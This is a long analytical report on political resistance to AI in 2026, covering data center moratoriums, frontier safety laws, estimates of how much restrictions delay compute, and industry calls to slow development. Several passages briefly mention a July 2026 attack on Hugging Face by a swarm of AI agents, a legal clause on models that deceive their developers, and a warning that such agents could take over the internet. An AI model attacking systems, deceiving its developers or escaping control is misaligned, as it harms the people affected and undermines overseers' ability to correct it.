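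Maine nearly became the first state with a general halt on data centers. In spring 2026, its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after legislators declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The state still ended its tax incentives for data centers, and in November, Maine voters approved three local six-month moratoriums.

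On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order halting new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. The halt lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the affected projects at $10 billion. Like Data Center Watch's totals, that figure includes projects that may go ahead later. Hochul has promoted the use of AI in state government, so her order is poor evidence of hostility to the technology.

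Other governors have targeted subsidies. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised to end a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year and ordered regulators to make sure data centers weren't raising residents' bills. Losing a tax break makes a project less profitable but doesn't forbid it, so the effect on construction depends on how much the company wants the site.

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national pause on new data centers in the United States, but Congress has not imposed one. Some other countries restricted data centers before ChatGPT existed. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and the Netherlands imposed a nine-month halt on the largest ones in early 2022. In Ireland, the grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin. These decisions suggest that strain on land and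 electricity is enough to cause a halt, even without fear of AI. Singapore's pause also pushed developers across the border to Johor, in Malaysia, which quickly became a major center for the industry.

### How the industry has responded

Developers now face organized opposition much more often. Andy Cvengros, who works on data center deals for the property company JLL, told Fortune that opposition was "becoming a huge problem" and that in seven or eight recent deals, opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put signs in people's yards.

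Companies can respond to local opposition by paying more of the cost of electricity. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates high enough to cover the power its data centers use, and several states are trying to make all large data centers do the same. These payments may not end the opposition, because most opponents in TrueDot's October poll gave a main reason other than higher bills. Some companies build their own power plants instead, but this can create new opposition, especially when the plants burn natural gas.

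The industry has also found allies in construction unions, whose members attend council meetings and answer complaints in person. Technology executives and developers rarely do this, according to Levy. Other developers have gone to court, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that some are already winning. Even the threat of a lawsuit can influence a council, as it did in Birmingham's decision on hearings.

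A company can also build somewhere else, and in most negotiations the threat to do so gives it power over officials who want the jobs and tax revenue. Miklian argues that the threat has little effect on residents who oppose the data center, because they want the company to leave. Developers have been looking deeper into rural areas for land, but Miklian did not track where refused projects went next. Without that information, it is impossible to say how many restrictions reduce the country's total computing capacity, and perhaps the pace of AI development, and how many only move that capacity elsewhere.

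Finally, the industry can ask state governments to override local ones. States have preempted many kinds of local rules. Miklian's records include 438 state bills on data centers, though he doesn't report how many would limit local powers. Federal help is less useful, because local authorities make most permitting decisions. State control is also risky for developers. New York's governor, for example, halted every large new project in the state with a single order. And legislators in a state such as Ohio would have to overrule towns where large majorities had just voted for restrictions.

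## How much political resistance has slowed AI development

Political resistance had not visibly slowed frontier AI by December 2026. Most restrictions on data centers are too new to have affected the computers that companies now use for training. If those restrictions last, they will most likely delay frontier AI by weeks or months, starting around 2028. Rules on products have had effects sooner, but mainly on who can use a model and when.

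### Capability, compute and adoption

Resistance could slow growth in frontier models' capability, the industry's compute or the adoption of AI products. These three have been growing at different rates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures capability by combining many tests into one index. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year.

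The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while because the leading developers are taking a larger share of the world's chips and running them for longer. But Epoch AI expects the longest training runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer ones would make little economic sense. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their own compute can grow only about as fast as total production.

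Revenue is a rough measure of adoption. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Adoption can also slow for reasons unrelated to politics. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, report that businesses are switching to cheaper models to control costs. They also report that Goldman Sachs has barred employees who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, expense and productivity.

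### What limits new computing capacity

A refused permit reduces compute only if the developer also had the chips, electricity and money to use the site. In the United States, electricity has been in seriously short supply. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) concluded in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid could not add capacity fast enough. They expected well over half of the new data centers built from 2028 onward to run on their own power plants. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data and forecasts about the industry.

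The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its total value. It rates speed as more important than energy prices or tax breaks. A developer facing a long dispute therefore has reason to offer the town better terms or look for another site.

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that the world would add more than 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, and warned that the main shortage could then shift from buildings to chips. One gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. If the shortage does shift, blocking a data center would reduce the industry's compute only slightly, because there would be no spare chips to put in it.

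Financial concerns also grew in fall 2026. In October, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus cite this estimate and the falls in AI share prices before the election as evidence that the November market crash had more to do with overinvestment than with fear of regulation.

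The bond market gives some support to the political explanation. *How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?*, an investor's analysis (Palihapitiya, 2026), compares how much more interest borrowers must pay than the US government. In the three months to 2 December, this premium rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points for data center projects, but by only 0.15 points for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Lenders had evidently become more worried about the projects than about the large companies that rent them. But the figures don't show whether lenders feared that projects would be blocked or that finished data centers would stand empty.

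The bank Barclays thinks permits could become as serious a limit as chips or power, according to Zhao, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Several problems often hold up the same project. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) attributes delays to Project Jupiter in New Mexico to local opposition, permits and trouble getting power. Regulators had blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply the site, and Oracle took legal steps to protect itself from the cost of the delays.

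Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data center capacity may be built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026). That estimate reflects shortages of workers, turbines and grid connections as well as opposition, so it doesn't measure the effect of political resistance alone. The Week also reports that almost half of the planned American projects come from first-time developers. Some of these projects would probably have failed anyway, and blocking those doesn't reduce the capacity that gets built.

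### How long a loss of capacity delays progress

A simple formula converts lost compute into lost time. Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year, and restrictions remove a share f of the compute that would otherwise exist. The industry then has only 1 − f of what it planned. In d extra years, that remainder grows by a factor of gᵈ, so the industry catches up with its original plan when (1 − f) × gᵈ = 1. Solving for d gives

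delay in years = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 4, losing 10 percent of compute costs about a month and losing 50 percent costs six months. The delays are short because compute that grows fourfold in a year doubles every six months, so an industry with half the compute it planned is only one doubling behind.

Of the three growth rates in the table, Epoch AI's figure for chip sales is the lowest and its figure for training compute is the highest. The middle rate, fourfold growth, matches the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

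| Share of compute lost | Delay at 2.5× a year | Delay at 4× a year | Delay at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 25% | 3.8 months | 2.5 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |

The share f is measured against all the compute that would have existed, including chips already in use. Suppose the industry has 1 unit of compute and plans to have 4 a year later, but restrictions block half of the 3 new units. It ends the year with 2.5 units, 37.5 percent less than planned, which means a delay of about four months.

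Restrictions that slow the growth of compute cause delays that lengthen over time. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. If it grows threefold a year, the same increase takes 4.2 years, about ten months longer. For a ten-thousandfold increase, the delay is about 20 months. A one-time loss of compute delays every later milestone by the same amount, as long as growth continues at its old rate.

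According to Palihapitiya, forecasts of how much American data center capacity will be delayed range from about 3 to 15 gigawatts. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecast that the United States would add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028. If all the delayed capacity had been due that year, the loss would be between 5 and 24 percent of American additions. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, losing the same percentage of it would delay its growth by between three weeks and three and a half months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because other countries are also building data centers and existing ones would keep running.

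The formula assumes that companies don't relocate. A developer that moves to another county loses only the extra time needed to find a site and get it approved, so the formula would overstate the damage.

It also assumes that progress depends on compute alone, although developers can find better ways to train a model on the same chips. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in fall 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Such gains could make up for some missing data centers. But human and automated researchers need compute for experiments,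 so a shortage could slow the search for better methods too.

The formula also doesn't show who would get less compute in a shortage. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Those developers could outbid other users, in which case the shortage would raise prices and slow adoption before it slowed the next frontier model.

MacCarthy and Klaus, by contrast, expect a compute shortage to reduce spending on training. They describe the race to train ever larger models as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company spends heavily because it fears that its rivals will. If compute became scarce and expensive for all of them, each could safely spend less on training and use its chips to serve paying customers. This would work only if the shortage affected rivals about equally. A company that had secured its data center sites early would have a strong incentive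 to keep training while the others fell behind.

### When the effect would appear

A data center that a county refused in 2026 probably would not have been built in time to train any of that year's models. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so one refused in June 2026 would probably have opened in mid-2028. xAI built its original Colossus data center much faster, in 122 days, but Epoch AI gives a more typical range of one to three years for very large sites.

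Local governments adopted 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson. Compute growth up to 2026 therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of the restrictions.

Political resistance is unlikely to delay much of the data center capacity due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 largest state markets was already under construction. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis had estimated that about 20 gigawatts of projects were in places with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. Most of the rest was exempt or wouldn't need the paused approvals until after the pause ended. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because SemiAnalysis sells its project data to subscribers.

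Statewide restrictions are a greater threat to the capacity planned for 2028. By Palihapitiya's count, nine states with about 41 percent of planned American capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who supports a pause. Just after the election, The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause. These counts are a poor guide to how much capacity the industry will lose. Palihapitiya notes that the pledges cover only new approvals, and builders have already started work on roughly half of what they plan to open in 2027 and 2028. SemiAnalysis estimated that New York's statewide halt had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt.

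Barkin and colleagues consider Texas the biggest single risk because they expect it to provide close to 30 percent of the capacity added in 2028. In August 2026, the state began an audit of data centers waiting to connect to its grid. On 21 September, it froze environmental permits, which prevented developers from avoiding the audit by building their own power plants.

Governor Greg Abbott could lift the freeze once the state finishes its audit and a review of water use. But Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, promised a moratorium until the legislature protects household bills, ends tax breaks for data centers and gives communities a say. The legislature's regular session runs from January to the end of May 2027. If the freeze lasts until the session ends, developers will have lost about eight months, and if it continues until new laws take effect in late summer, they will have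 lost nearly a year.

### Product rules in Europe and bans in schools

European regulators have delayed several AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023, but people in the European Union had to wait until July because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy. Meta introduced its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. In between, at the Irish regulator's request, it paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' posts. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones about five months after its American release, and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

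These delays reduced adoption in Europe, but there is little sign that they slowed development of the underlying models, which the companies had already released elsewhere. The delays also came from privacy and competition law, so they are weak evidence about hostility to AI. Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for late products, and Apple's explanation in particular is hard to check.

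The AI Act applies more directly to frontier developers. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The law adds work to a release but doesn't impose a fixed wait, because developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

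The EU has postponed another part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. They were due to apply in August 2026. These duties mostly concern how businesses build and use AI for particular purposes, so the delay probably helps adoption more than frontier development.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT shows how quickly users can adapt. At the end of March 2023, the country's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which suggests that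 many people soon regained access to ChatGPT.

The EU's general privacy law had longer-lasting effects after it began to apply in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that European firms reduced their data processing by 15 percent relative to similar American firms. A strict rule can therefore discourage new products for years. But neither study covered frontier AI, and a company that spends billions on training can afford compliance costs that would ruin the maker of a small app.

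School bans also affect adoption. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. In September 2026, the city banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. Students can still use chatbots on their own devices at home, and the bans don't directly affect how developers train models.

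### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

Some writers predicted a damaging backlash before AI was a major political issue. One was Trevor Klee, in an essay for a 2022 competition run by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund. The organizers put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 percent, but Klee argued it was 2 percent. He expected a less advanced AI system to cause a widely publicized accident, and public anger to then produce enough regulation to delay AGI by decades. He believed the same thing had happened to nuclear power. He thought China would follow, because its government suppresses anything that might threaten its control.

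In 2023, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash that would stigmatize AI research and bring regulation. Skeptics replied that AI research would be harder to stop than nuclear power or genetic engineering, because it can be done in private without controlled materials or special laboratories. This argument now applies less to frontier models, which need enormous data centers that neighbors can see and oppose.

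Klee and Miller were right to expect a backlash, but it has not yet had the effects Klee described. He imagined "padlocks placed on server rooms" and federal officials reviewing every change to an algorithm. Instead, it was mostly town councils and county boards that acted, and they restricted buildings. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of publicized accident he had in mind. It led to lawsuits, but no government stopped AI development because of it.

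Meanwhile, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd compared 18 months of results with predictions by AI researchers, company heads, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company heads slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

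Other reviews mostly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in a large earlier tournament had also underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

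Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecaster in one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

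Todd's result does not refute Klee or Miller. The forecasters he scored were predicting test scores and revenue, and they could have been too cautious for reasons unrelated to politics. Todd attributes his own errors partly to doubts about whether a recent acceleration would last. The rapid progress shows that any slowing from resistance before fall 2026 was small compared with the forces pushing AI forward, but it doesn't show what effect restrictions adopted in 2026 will have.

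The effect of restrictions on data centers also depends on how soon AI takes over its own research. Lifland and colleagues predict that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, most data centers refused in 2026 would have opened too late to affect that milestone. If automating research takes another decade, restrictions will have much longer to limit the supply of compute.

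### How resistance could speed AI up

Opposition can also provoke reactions that help AI developers. The threat of state AI laws led the industry to spend heavily on elections and to lobby for federal preemption, which has so far failed in Congress. The federal government has also identified public land for data centers, including a site in Ohio that could hold up to 8 gigawatts, according to Zhao. But the White House announced its plan to speed up construction in July 2025, before most of the local restrictions, so resistance can't be the plan's main cause.

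Restrictions in one country may encourage companies to build in another, which could speed development if the new site opens sooner. The Carnegie Endowment urges democracies that struggle to attract data centers to remove obstacles such as slow permits. But building abroad has its own problems. The Week reports that Google had to stop work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*.

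Rivalry with China could have a similar effect if fear of losing ground led the federal government to override local opposition. Such fears overstate how much computing power China has to take advantage of an American delay. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't show the overall gap between the countries, and politicians may act on their fears regardless.

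Resistance might also protect the industry from overspending. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who wrote that the backlash "might save them from themselves". MacCarthy and Klaus imagine an industry that plans 1,000 data centers when there is demand for only 100. Blocking the other 900 would save a lot of money and could prevent a crash that would slow AI for years. But they also expect developers to respond by spending less on training new models, which might make the industry more profitable while frontier capabilities advance more slowly.

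## What political resistance has done to safety work

Few of the rules that political resistance has produced concern the safety of frontier models. Laws on frontier safety came mainly from safety advocates and sympathetic legislators, and they made companies' existing promises legally binding. During 2026 the leading AI companies began asking for limits on how fast they develop AI. Public hostility may have encouraged them, but the July attack on Hugging Face probably mattered more.

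### How many of the rules concern frontier models

All 603 local restrictions and all 438 state bills in Miklian's records are about data centers. Other state AI laws mostly deal with deepfakes, chatbots for children and the government's own use of AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. Only two state laws from that year, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were written mainly to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. That is roughly 2 percent, though the count includes resolutions, which have no legal force. The Illinois auditing bill would be a third such law.

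Congress has enacted no law on frontier safety, and the AI bills that got furthest in 2026 were about children. The Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that even narrow attempts at regulation have failed. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

Public resistance did little to bring about the two state laws. SB 53 grew out of a stricter California bill that AI safety groups supported and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for the new bill. Legislators in both states passed their bills in 2025, before most of the local fights over data centers. General worry about AI may still have made the bills easier to pass.

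### California, New York and the European Union

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report on their risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or let the state stop a release.

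New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the bill and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The final version has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and creates an office to oversee developers.

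The EU also requires testing, which developers carry out themselves. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
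| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁵ calculations |
| What developers publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California | Summary of training data; safety reports go mainly to the Commission |
| Testing | Developers describe and follow their own methods | Much the same as in California | Developers must test for systemic risks |
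| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws changed less inside the companies than the list of duties suggests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024. But companies could break their voluntary promises without breaking the law. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish a safety report until the following month. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their report by the time they release the model.

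Under SB 53, a company still writes the framework that the state will judge it by, so it has a reason to keep the wording vague. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for systems with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods, and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

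The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. The attack injured nobody, but the state could argue that OpenAI had to report it under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. California's November lawsuit over the attack seeks an injunction and abatement (an order to remove a public danger) as well as fines. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only fines, so the state must be relying at least partly on other laws.

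Federal officials have delayed frontier models without using any of these laws. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's full release and restrict access to it after officials found it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. These decisions came from concern about national security and had little to do with hostile voters.

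### Whether delay buys time for safety research

Even rules that ignore safety could help if they gave researchers more time. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers will eventually build models that could cause a catastrophe if their training or safeguards failed.
2. Researchers don't yet know how to make such models reliably safe, but they are making progress.
3. Slower growth in capabilities would give researchers longer before those models exist.
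4. They would use that time to find and fix problems that would otherwise remain.

Anthropic's chief executive argues in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 would have been of little use, because models were then too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If he is right, the value of a delay depends heavily on when it happens.

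The effect of a delay on safety also depends on whether safety research keeps its pace. Suppose dangerous models would arrive in T years and a restriction delays them by d years. If safety research continues at its old rate, researchers complete d / T more work before those models arrive. If T is two years, the delays that data center restrictions might cause, from three weeks to three and a half months, would add between 3 and 15 percent. But safety researchers need computers too, and the gain disappears if the restriction slows their work by d / (T + d), which is 13 percent for the longest of those delays.

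One objection to a pause is that it could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. If developers stop training larger models while chip factories keep running, they will have a lot of spare compute when the pause ends. They could then train a far more capable model in one step, without the intermediate models that researchers could have learned from. This objection applies less to limits on data centers than to limits on training, because data center limits reduce the number of chips in use. But companies could still find more efficient training methods, and a shortage of compute gives them a strong reason to look.

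A treaty could limit the jump by controlling AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until they can proceed safely, while leaving current applications available. The plan would cap the size of training runs and track chips to catch violations. Both the United States and China would have to accept inspections, and neither has agreed to.

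Delay can also hurt cautious developers. If a careful company slows down and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the first dangerous model. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' position this way. A rule binding every company in a country would remove the problem there, but not between countries. Amodei accepts this limit, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the extra year or two he hopes for would probably require China's cooperation.

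Local restrictions on data centers handle this problem badly. They affect American companies unevenly, depending on where each has bought land, and do not affect Chinese ones. Counties do not consider a company's safety record when deciding whether to grant it a permit.

The most serious objection to relying on such restrictions is that they don't direct anyone's effort toward safety. A developer that loses a site might respond by moving engineers to efficiency, or by saving its remaining compute for paying customers. As supporters of a halt can point out, universities, governments and non-profits would keep working on safety during the delay whatever the companies did, but much of that research requires access to the newest models, which the companies control.

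Refusing a data center that would have opened in 2028 also does almost nothing about more immediate dangers. Amodei warned in his September essay that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

### The industry's calls to slow down

AI companies had asked for regulation before, but in 2026 their leaders began to say that development might be going too fast. In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause its training. Sam Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

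A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter said the world might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it did not ask for a stop or a pause.

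In his September essay, Amodei went further, saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

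Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Donald Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". Two weeks later, he and six companies signed the White House accord, which asks each developer for outside audits, board oversight and an internal team to check its safeguards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

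On 30 November, after the midterms, Amodei (2026) published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and to limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that his plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, and government power to block training or release. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

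Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it needed the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment and related projects.

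That transfer is the clearest sign of more safety work at a frontier developer in 2026, but it is weak evidence for the effect of political resistance. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. He did not mention voters, but Berkowitz suggests that the companies wanted to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others, and notes that data centers were unpopular and the midterms were close. Both explanations could be true. Political pressure alone would not explain why the calls to slow down came so soon after the attack, since opposition to data centers had been growing all year.

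### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to shield established companies from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of this in both September and November. He argued that a large company with one family of models can easily absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that these costs would be much harder on the many businesses that build small custom models.

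This argument is strong against rules that cover every model, but weaker against laws like SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. But some safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. If legislators extended the rules to small models, Sacks's objection would be stronger.

Critics on the left are also suspicious of the companies. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call the proposed coordination a cartel and suggest that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason for a slowdown. They want the government to use existing laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that competition is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out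 that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

Karpf's point suggests that a speed limit can preserve the companies' current ranking even if it burdens them all equally, a problem that exempting small companies would not solve. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. If an agency set the limits, the danger of a cartel would be lower, though the companies would still lobby the agency.

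Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue after a product harms them, to a system of approvals. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that the EU is adding strict liability to its AI rules from 9 December. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm and lets them decide how. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

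In September, Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's later six-week delay partly meets this challenge. Anthropic lost time and imposed nothing on its competitors, which is hard to explain as an attempt to shut them out. But the delay was short, and Anthropic could end it because it had set the delay itself.

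### The AI safety institutes

The Trump administration has changed the priorities of the US government's main center for testing frontier models. The Biden administration announced the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

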